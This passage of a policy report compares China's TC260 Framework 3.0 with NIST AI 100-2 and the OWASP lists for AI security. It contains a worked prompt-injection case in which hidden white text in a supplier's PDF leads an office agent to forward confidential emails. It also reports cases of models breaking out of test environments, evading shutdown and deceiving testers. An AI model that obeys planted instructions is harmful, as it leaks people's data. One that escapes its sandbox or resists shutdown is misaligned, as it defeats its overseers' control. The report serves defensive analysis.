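The next group of application risks concerns embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. TC260 covers misleading or obstructed sensors, physical accidents, harm to people who interact closely with machines, and failures that spread through groups of machines. Familiar flaws such as hallucination can cause these accidents. For example, a warehouse robot may injure someone if its model hallucinates a clear path.

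A further group covers AI's effects on cybersecurity in general. AI lets unskilled people launch complex attacks by describing them in ordinary language, and defences that rely on fixed rules or samples of known attacks may fail against attacks that adapt. TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may launch an attack without being told to. In a box, it reports that during research and testing, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. These risks extend beyond the company that runs the AI, since the victim may not use AI at all.

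### How much space the countermeasures get

The chapter on technical countermeasures follows the three classes of risk and takes up about six pages of the Chinese text. According to TC260's table of contents, about two of those pages cover inherent risks and three cover application risks. An appendix, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", is about nine pages long, which is longer than the whole chapter on technical countermeasures. The other two appendices, on risk grading and on principles for trustworthy AI, total about five pages.

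The English text uses two names for the same class of risk. TC260 uses "secondary safety risks" in the heading of the risk section and "derivative safety risks" in the heading of the matching countermeasures. The Chinese term is the same in both headings.

### What changed since 2025

The state television interviewer in 杭州网's report singled out the separate groups for agents and embodied AI as a very obvious change, although Framework 2.0 had already defined agents. Wen replied that the new groups reflect a structural shift in governance. In the internet era, people's activities moved from the physical world into the virtual one. Now what agents do on a computer can also have consequences in the physical world.

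Several technical risks also changed:

| Subject | Framework 2.0 | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | The definition of an adversarial attack could include them | The injection item describes them directly |
| Data poisoning | The definition emphasises harm to the model's probability distribution | Also includes knowledge bases, web sources and agent memory |
| Flaws in software components | Apparently an application risk | An inherent risk |
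| Models that escape human control | A derivative risk of future systems | Still a derivative risk, but present-day misbehaviour is also an inherent risk |

The most important of these changes is probably how the framework treats misbehaving models. In 2025, TC260 warned that future systems might copy themselves and compete with humans for control. It now describes reported cases in which models evaded shutdown and deceived testers, and it lists this behavior alongside hallucination. Developers therefore have to address it now, rather than leave it to people who study the long-term future.

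The change for software components is less certain because the evidence for it comes from commentators' descriptions of Framework 2.0. If TC260 moved these flaws in 2025, it has moved them back to where they were in 2024.

央广网 reports that the new edition also puts more emphasis on grading risks, matching safeguards to the grade and giving advice that companies can carry out. In the same report, Li Yangchun, whose academy helped to draft the new edition, said that the content and scope of tests should change as the technology does, and that emergency tests should supplement regular ones throughout a system's life.

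### What drove the revision

TC260's preface attributes the revision mainly to a year of technical progress. Models became better at reasoning, planning long tasks and remembering long contexts, while agents became better at using tools and working across applications. Assistants and phones with built-in agents brought these abilities to ordinary users. TC260 summarises the change as a move from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". Wen gives much the same explanation and dates the shift to the end of 2025.

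The preface also says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, as models and algorithms learn to optimise and improve themselves. It says people should watch whether AI's speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. In its general principles, TC260 calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks and for prompt action against dangers to human survival.

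Chinese concern about such risks had been growing for some time. Before the third edition, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda. The speaker attributed this largely to the technology itself and partly to groups within China that had won some attention from the leadership, but thought that officials had not yet made up their minds. Four days before the launch, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. In May, it had reported that Concordia's own monitoring of leading models showed better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control.

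Foreign warnings probably mattered less. The Straits Times reported on the day of the launch that warnings from researchers at the American developer Anthropic had drawn attention in China, but that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. The warnings had only just become prominent, so a committee could hardly have written a long document in response to them.

Diplomacy may have affected how people read the framework more than it affected the framework's contents. Concordia AI presented the framework as a sign of China's position before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump. TC260 names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for international work. In 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that this new body would represent China and its allies abroad while the CAC concentrated on domestic rules. The third edition is consistent with that prediction,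 though TC260 still provides an English text for foreign readers.

Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) uses the preface's warning and urges the United States and China to slow their AI race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. According to the newspaper's summary, AI "may show" a self-accelerating trend, whereas the Chinese text states that the trend has already appeared.

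The framework differs from Thorbecke on slowing down. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" and wants regulators to use sandboxes, controlled trials in which companies can test new products and correct mistakes. Wen told state television that safeguards should become stricter if a project proves riskier and looser if it proves safer, 华侨网 reports. Adjusting safeguards this way requires reliable measurements of risk, and China still lacks the routine tests Wang Zhiwei called for.

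## How the current categories map onto one another

A company may sell the same AI product to a Chinese customer who asks about Framework 3.0 and an American one who asks about OWASP. To test the product once and report the results under both sets of headings, the company needs to know which headings cover the same problem.

Nobody seems to have published a mapping between Framework 3.0 and NIST AI 100-2 or the OWASP lists, so the one below is this report's own. It covers the security-relevant items among TC260's inherent risks and its risks for agents and embodied AI. An item counts as security-relevant if an attacker or a foreign government can cause it, or if the AI system itself gets past security measures. The NIST identifiers come from the index in NIST AI 100-2, without the NISTAML prefix.

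In a close match, a tester would look for mostly the same events under both headings. In a partial match, one heading leaves out a substantial share of what the other covers. "Absent" means the list has no entry for the problem, even if its text mentions the problem. TC260's injection and memory items each combine several problems, so each takes up more than one row.

| Framework 3.0 item | NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | OWASP 2026 | OWASP agent list |
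|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable safety mechanisms | Partial: prompt injection for misuse .018 | Partial: LLM01, LLM05 | Absent |
| Injection: adversarial examples | **Close**: evasion .022, .025 | Partial: LLM01 | Absent |
| Injection: malicious instructions | **Close**: prompt injection .015, .018 | **Close**: LLM01 | Partial: ASI01 |
| Injection: altered weights and backdoors | **Close**: backdoor poisoning .023, model poisoning .026, .051 | **Close**: LLM05 | Partial: ASI04 |
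| Unintended behaviour | Absent | Partial: LLM03 | **Close**: ASI10 |
| Weak robustness | Partial: evasion .022 | Partial: LLM01 | Absent |
| Data poisoning | **Close**: data poisoning .013, indirect prompt injection .015 | **Close**: LLM05, LLM09 | Partial: ASI06 |
| Improper data processing: leaks | **Close**: .036, .037, .038 | **Close**: LLM02 | Absent |
| Synthetic data: recovery of the originals | Partial: reconstruction .032 | Partial: LLM02 | Absent |
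| Computing security | Partial: energy-latency .014 | Partial: LLM06 | Absent |
| Component security | Partial: model poisoning .051 | **Close**: LLM04 | Partial: ASI04 |
| Supply chain (cut-off) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Agents: identity and permissions | Partial: compromise of connected resources .039 | Partial: LLM03 | **Close**: ASI03 |
| Agents: reasoning and planning | Partial: indirect prompt injection .015 | Partial: LLM01 | Partial: ASI01, ASI10 |
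| Agents: tool calls | Partial: indirect prompt injection .015 | Partial: LLM04 | Partial: ASI02, ASI04 |
| Agents: contaminated memory | Absent | Partial: LLM01 | **Close**: ASI06 |
| Agents: memory kept too long, distorted or stolen | Absent | Partial: LLM02 | Absent |
| Robots: misled sensors | Partial: evasion .022 | Absent | Absent |
| Robots: failures in groups of machines | Absent | Absent | Partial: ASI07, ASI08 |

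Four rows have close matches in both NIST AI 100-2 and OWASP's list for language models: malicious instructions, altered weights and backdoors, data poisoning, and leaks. A company could probably reuse many of its test results for these. No row has a close match in all three columns, largely because OWASP covers problems with the model itself in its language model list rather than its agent list. Supply cut-offs are the only problem in the table with no counterpart in any column.

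Partial matches need the most care, because a company can easily mistake them for complete ones. For example, TC260's robustness item covers both evasion attacks and ordinary conditions such as fog. A camera system that withstands every attack in NIST's evasion category may still fail in fog.

Some of these grades are debatable. For example, data poisoning could count as only a partial match for NIST, because TC260's single item spans two kinds of NIST entry. NIST's next edition may also fill its gaps on agents, because the draft has a separate index for attacks on them.

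### The closest matches

**Poisoning** matches well because under each list the attacker must be able to change data that the model learns from or reads, and the repairs are the same. But NIST AI 100-2 separates poisoning that makes a model worse overall from poisoning that changes a few chosen answers or plants a backdoor. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could report a poisoning test under TC260's heading after testing only for the first kind.

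Two summaries of the same OWASP list classify malicious fine-tuning differently. Invicti places it under data and model poisoning, while CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* places it under hidden context exposure. Invicti's placement makes more sense, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas hidden context is text that the model reads.

TC260's component item and OWASP's supply-chain entry match closely on **component compromise**. Both would cover a flawed software library or a plugin with malicious code, but they differ in emphasis. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP extends the entry beyond ordinary software to third-party models, training data and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. TC260's examples are mostly software, protocols and the services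 that agents call.

Suppose the online shop buys a library, an adapter and a set of training examples from one supplier, and all three contain something malicious. OWASP's supply-chain entry covers all three. Framework 3.0 puts the library under component security, the adapter under injection attacks (as a backdoor) and the examples under data poisoning. NIST AI 100-2 covers the adapter and the examples but leaves the library to conventional software security. A supplier check based only on Framework 3.0's component security category could therefore miss the malicious adapter and examples.

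**Data leaks** match because each list covers extracting confidential information through a model's answers. TC260 says that knowledge and sensitive details from the training data remain hidden in the model's parameters and can leak for several reasons, including weak protection, questions designed to draw them out, and a failure to make the model "forget" them. Vassilev and colleagues would add that a model that seems to have forgotten something may still reveal it under attack, so developers should test for this after removing data.

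The match covers only part of TC260's item, which also includes unlawful data collection. That is a separate problem from leakage, because a company can leak data it collected with consent.

On **agents' permissions and memory**, only TC260's framework and the OWASP agent list, which came out nine months earlier, match closely. For permissions, both cover stolen credentials and agents with too much authority. The excessive agency entry in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers only excess authority, so it doesn't include the theft of credentials from an agent with narrow permissions.

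TC260 distinguishes the short-term context an agent keeps during a task from the long-term memory it stores as vectors. OWASP's entry, "memory and context poisoning", covers tampering with either. TC260 also includes memories that an agent keeps for too long or records wrongly, and these need different tests. A tester can check for poisoning by planting a false note and seeing whether the agent acts on it later. To check whether the agent keeps data too long, the tester has to ask it to delete a customer's details and then search its memory for them.

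### Words that suggest the wrong match

A compliance tool that matched headings by their wording would make several mistakes:

| Word | TC260 | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Another country cuts off chips, software, tools or services | Poisoned data or models from others | Flawed or tampered software, models, data and add-ons from others |
| Injection | Adversarial examples, malicious instructions, altered weights and backdoors | Text that competes with more trusted instructions | Input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, sometimes by accident |
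| Poisoning | Tampering with training data or with sources the model consults in use | Mostly tampering during training | Tampering with training data, fine-tuning or embeddings |
| Misuse | People use AI for the wrong purpose or in the wrong way | Someone gets around restrictions on a generative system | An agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way (ASI02) |

**Supply chain** is the most misleading of these categories because the obvious match is wrong. OWASP's LLM04 corresponds to TC260's component item, and TC260's supply-chain item has no counterpart in the other lists. Purchasing staff, rather than security staff, will probably handle that item. They might keep spare chips or make sure the product also runs on another manufacturer's hardware.

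The **injection** categories in OWASP and TC260 overlap, but neither fully contains the other. A product that passes a test for OWASP's prompt injection entry has covered only one of the four techniques in TC260's injection item. To cover the rest, the company also needs tests for evasion, altered weights and backdoors. TC260's item describes only deliberate attacks, so it leaves out the accidental injections that OWASP's entry includes.

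**Poisoning** is harder to match across the frameworks when the attacker changes a retrieval store. For example, a malicious review in an online shop could contain either a false statement or an instruction.

TC260 counts both the false statement and the instruction as data poisoning, and it also counts the instruction as an injection attack. NIST AI 100-2 puts "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection. OWASP's poisoning, prompt injection and retrieval entries could all apply, and the false statement could also count as misinformation once the assistant repeats it.

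*OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide by the cloud security company Wiz, classifies an instruction planted in a retrieved passage as indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs write access to something the application reads, but not to the application. Any label therefore leads to similar practical advice, which is to control who can add documents to the store.

A company could record where the attacker made the change and whether the text contained an instruction. Those two facts are enough to classify most such cases under any of the lists later.

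### A planted document in an office

Suppose a company gives its purchasing department an agent that can search a shared folder, read the employees' mail and send messages. An outsider pretending to be a supplier submits a price list as a PDF with hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, to find recent emails about contract negotiations and forward them to an outside address. An employee saves the file in the folder. A week later, a colleague asks the agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent forwards six confidential emails while preparing the comparison.

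| Step | Framework 3.0 | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price list enters the folder | Data poisoning | Indirect prompt injection .015 | LLM09, ASI06 |
| The model follows the hidden text | Injection attacks; reasoning and planning | Indirect prompt injection .015 | LLM01, ASI01 |
| The agent searches the mailbox | Identity and permissions | Compromise of connected resources .039 | LLM03, ASI03 |
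| The agent sends the emails | Improper data processing | Compromise of connected resources .039 | LLM02, ASI02 |

The incident falls under five TC260 items, two NIST identifiers and eight OWASP entries. If the company had 12 such incidents in a year and filed each under every category that applied, it would have 60 records under TC260, 24 under NIST and 96 under OWASP. These totals can't be used to compare companies that follow different lists.

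TC260's injection item also fits the incident a little awkwardly, because its wording on malicious instructions concerns illegal information, and a contract email contains none. The term "hijacked goals" in TC260's reasoning and planning item describes the incident better.

The lists also lead to different defences. Because TC260 sorts problems by the part at fault, a company using Framework 3.0 would look for a fix at each step. It could restrict who adds files to the folder, narrow the agent's permissions and keep records of what the agent reads and sends. 央广网 says such measures are meant to ensure that a company can detect, locate and deal with a problem. In this case, the records would show which file contained the instruction and whether other tasks had used it.

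A company using NIST AI 100-2 would start with the attack. It could mark outside text as untrusted, train the model to rank instructions by source, and search files for hidden commands. Since some prompt injections will still succeed, it should also not give a model that reads outsiders' files access to confidential mail.

The OWASP lists draw attention to what the agent can do. The agent does not need to send mail to compare prices, so the company could remove that function or let the agent write drafts for an employee to send. This is probably the easiest way to stop the leak, but it makes the agent less useful for other work. An employee who approves dozens of drafts a day may also stop reading them, which relates to OWASP's entry on human-agent trust.

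Security engineers call the combination behind this leak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide to testing against the list, uses the idea to explain why filtering is a losing strategy. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak. The purchasing agent has to read outsiders' price lists, so the company must restrict one of the other two, for instance by comparing prices in a session with no access to the mailbox.

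Separate sessions help only if they do not share a memory. If the agent saves the hidden instruction as a note while comparing prices, it may read the note the next day in a session with mailbox access. The company would then also need checks for contaminated memory, which Framework 3.0 and the OWASP agent list include but NIST's current edition lacks.

### Categories without a counterpart

Several items in Framework 3.0 have no direct equivalent in NIST AI 100-2 or the OWASP lists. Improper training content, unclear training sources and poor annotation concern whether data are lawful, documented and correctly labelled. Bias and explainability concern whether a system treats people fairly and whether anyone can understand its decisions. NIST AI 100-2 covers these problems only when an attacker is involved, and neither OWASP list has a separate entry for any of them.

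Some still affect security. TC260 notes that an opaque algorithm makes faults harder to trace and correct. If a loan system suddenly approves applicants it used to reject, an investigator may be unable to tell whether someone poisoned it or ordinary retraining changed its behaviour. Poor annotation can also hide an attack, because a few deliberately wrong labels look much like a tired worker's mistakes.

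Hallucination also needs no attacker, but unlike these categories, it closely matches an OWASP entry, misinformation. It is absent from NIST's index because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary.

Of these documents, only NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the model. This matters when a buyer compares test results. Suppose one supplier reports that its image classifier resisted 98% of attacks and another reports 80%. If the first supplier's testers could only send images and see the answers, while the second's had the model's weights, the second classifier could well be the stronger one. A report organised by TC260's or OWASP's headings has no obvious place to record what the testers knew.

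Membership inference and property inference also have NIST identifiers but no item of their own in TC260's or OWASP's list. A hospital's model could pass a leak test because it never repeats a patient's record, yet an outsider might still work out from its errors that a certain patient was in the training data. TC260's item on data processing and OWASP's on sensitive information are broad enough to cover such inferences, but a developer reading either would more likely test for repeated names and numbers.

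Improper output handling, in which other software uses the model's output without checking it, is OWASP's clearest addition. TC260 has no item for it under inherent or agent risks, and its component item fits only loosely because the receiving software may work as its developers intended. NIST has no identifier for it either.

Hidden context exposure has a partial counterpart in NIST's "prompt extraction" (.035), which covers the theft of a system prompt but does not obviously cover tool schemas. Framework 3.0 has no item for either among its inherent and agent risks. The OWASP agent list also includes insecure communication between agents. TC260 comes closest in its risks for groups of robots, where it mentions flawed coordination protocols and malicious machines joining the group. Software agents that exchange forged messages have much the same problem.

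### Published crosswalks

Organisations have published many mappings between AI frameworks, usually called crosswalks. The largest for OWASP's lists, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. In its description, OWASP names NIST, ISO, MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and the EU AI Act as examples, but no Chinese document. The crosswalk appeared two weeks before Framework 3.0, too early to include it.

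Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes an earlier version, 2.0.0, in more detail. That version mapped 41 vulnerabilities from three lists. The headline count is 20 frameworks, but the individual files cover 24. These include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, several international standards, and rules for banks and payment cards, but no Chinese document and no NIST AI 100-2. OWASP has presumably added one to five frameworks since, depending on which count it used. One could be Chinese, though OWASP would probably have mentioned such an unusual addition.

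The crosswalk's design may partly explain why it omits NIST AI 100-2. Each file lists the controls in one framework that address each OWASP vulnerability, while NIST AI 100-2 is mainly a classification of attacks. But the crosswalk includes MITRE ATLAS, which is also organised around attacks, so the format does not rule out NIST AI 100-2. Language may be a barrier to mapping China's framework. At version 2.0.0, the project had Spanish, Japanese and German translations under way and was inviting French and Portuguese ones, but had no Chinese one. The project provides a template for new mappings, so a volunteer could add Framework 3.0 using its official English text.

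The appendix to OWASP's 2026 list has the same gap. Cyber Security News reports that the appendix maps the list's ten entries to OWASP's own lists for agents and data security, three MITRE catalogues, two NIST documents on risk management and a set of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an online guide, compares the 2025 list for language models with OWASP's lists for agents and for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. It maps all 30 entries to MITRE ATLAS and the AI Risk Management Framework.

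NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists user-submitted mappings between other resources and the AI Risk Management Framework, rather than AI 100-2. The other resource must be free to use, as Framework 3.0 is, and the mapping must be accurate and must not advertise a product. Listing a mapping would not mean that NIST endorsed it, and the mapping would not help anyone compare attacks, because the AI Risk Management Framework is about how an organisation manages risk.

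Academic work has not made this comparison either. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compares 52 case studies from MITRE ATLAS with the OWASP list for language models. It finds substantial but uneven agreement and identifies three types of gap. Applying its method to TC260's categories would be a useful check because the method starts from recorded cases rather than headings.

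In China, *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes existing classifications of language-model risks as fragmented. It proposes its own classification, which divides risks into inherent and application risks, much as TC260 does. The researchers then use standard "risk label cards" to analyse real cases, with AI and human experts working together, and grade each risk as high, medium or low. The grading adapts DREAD, an older scoring method based on how much damage an attack does, how easily attackers can repeat it and carry it out, how many people it affects and how easy the flaw is to find. The paper therefore adds another classification that could be mapped, but does not map the existing lists onto one another.

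The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compared NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with, among others, an international standard and Singapore's AI Verify, and also noted a gap in research comparing technical controls. In China, trade associations could help fill this gap. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told 央广网 that these associations could collect cases, share incident reports with companies and develop standards from them. A shared collection of cases would be a good basis for a crosswalk, because people could check whether they sort the same case the same way.

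### Are the gaps flaws?

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that NIST AI 100-2, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists each cover only part of AI security and safety, and proposes one classification for the whole life of a system. This classification would bring together harmful content, tampering with models and data, attacks on running systems, and problems among connected agents, such as collusion.

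The purchasing agent's leak supports this argument. If a data team checked the folder, a model team the refusals and an IT team the permissions, each using its own list, they might all miss that harmless-looking settings combine into a leak. Cisco sells security products and would benefit if customers adopted its classification. But two of its researchers co-wrote NIST AI 100-2, so the company knows the narrower approach well.

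The opposing argument is that the publishers had different purposes. Vassilev and colleagues describe their terminology as a starting point that is not meant to be exhaustive. OWASP limits its list to ten entries so that busy developers will read it. Geopolitechs describes TC260's framework as a governance "toolbox" that lays the groundwork for more detailed rules, and Sheehan and Singer see it as both a technical reference and a possible basis for future policy. A document with that role has to mention unlawful data and bias, even if security engineers can do little about them.

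A subject missing from one document may also be covered in another from the same publisher. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of its separate AI Exchange, covers attacks on the environment where engineers prepare data and train models. Developers worried about hijacked training jobs would find more help there than in either top ten.

A document's purpose convincingly explains the absence of subjects its publisher deliberately left out, so NIST's omission of bias is not a flaw. Purpose explains gaps within a document's own scope less convincingly. TC260 set out to list flaws in models, so its omission of model extraction looks like an oversight. NIST's document also lacks an entry for agents' memory, which is within its scope, but the document's age explains this gap better than oversight does.

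OWASP's weak coverage of altered images is only partly justified by its focus on language models. The gap makes sense for a program that handles only text, but many language models now accept images. OWASP has added instructions hidden in images, but an altered image can also mislead a model without containing an instruction, for example by making a damaged product look intact.

A single classification would be longer and would need updating whenever any part of the field changed, and companies would still need to know what a Chinese regulator or an American customer meant by a term. Good crosswalks between the existing lists would solve more of the immediate problem.

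### What a company could still miss

Following one set of headings leaves different problems uncovered:

| The company follows only | It could still miss |
|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | Model extraction; membership inference; model output that other software runs as code; exposed system prompts and tool schemas |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Flawed software libraries; excessive permissions; invented answers; bias; unlawful training data; supply cut-offs |
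| Both OWASP lists | Altered images that cause wrong labels; misled sensors; membership inference; hijacked training jobs; bias; unlawful training data; supply cut-offs |

Which of these matter depends on the product. Suppose the online shop adds a system that approves refunds from photographs of damaged goods. The system is a predictive model that produces no text, so most of OWASP's list for language models does not apply. A customer could slightly alter a photograph so that the system classifies an intact lamp as broken, and NIST's entries on evasion describe how to test for that. The shop also needs to know whether the system rejects genuine claims more often when the photographs come from cheap phones. Of the three documents, only TC260's framework covers this kind of bias.

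A Chinese developer that had worked only from Framework 3.0 would have different extra tests to run before selling an assistant abroad. It should check what happens when the assistant's answers contain code, and whether a customer can copy much of the model through ordinary queries. Many foreign buyers will expect the first test because OWASP has covered the subject in every edition since 2023.

A foreign company entering China that has worked carefully through NIST and OWASP will have covered most of the attacks but little of the law. For example, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that a Chinese national standard from April 2025, which it translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), requires developers to get explicit permission to train on copyrighted works. Tests for poisoning or prompt injection would not reveal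 a breach of this rule. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly, but a newcomer can hardly rely on weak enforcement.

A company that follows TC260's framework closely may still lack clear guidance on AI security risks that also fall under other laws. Wang Zhiwei, the CAC official, told 央广网 that China still needs more specific requirements and better technical tools for risks that overlap with data security and personal information protection. The purchasing agent's leak would be such a case if the six emails contained employees' personal details.
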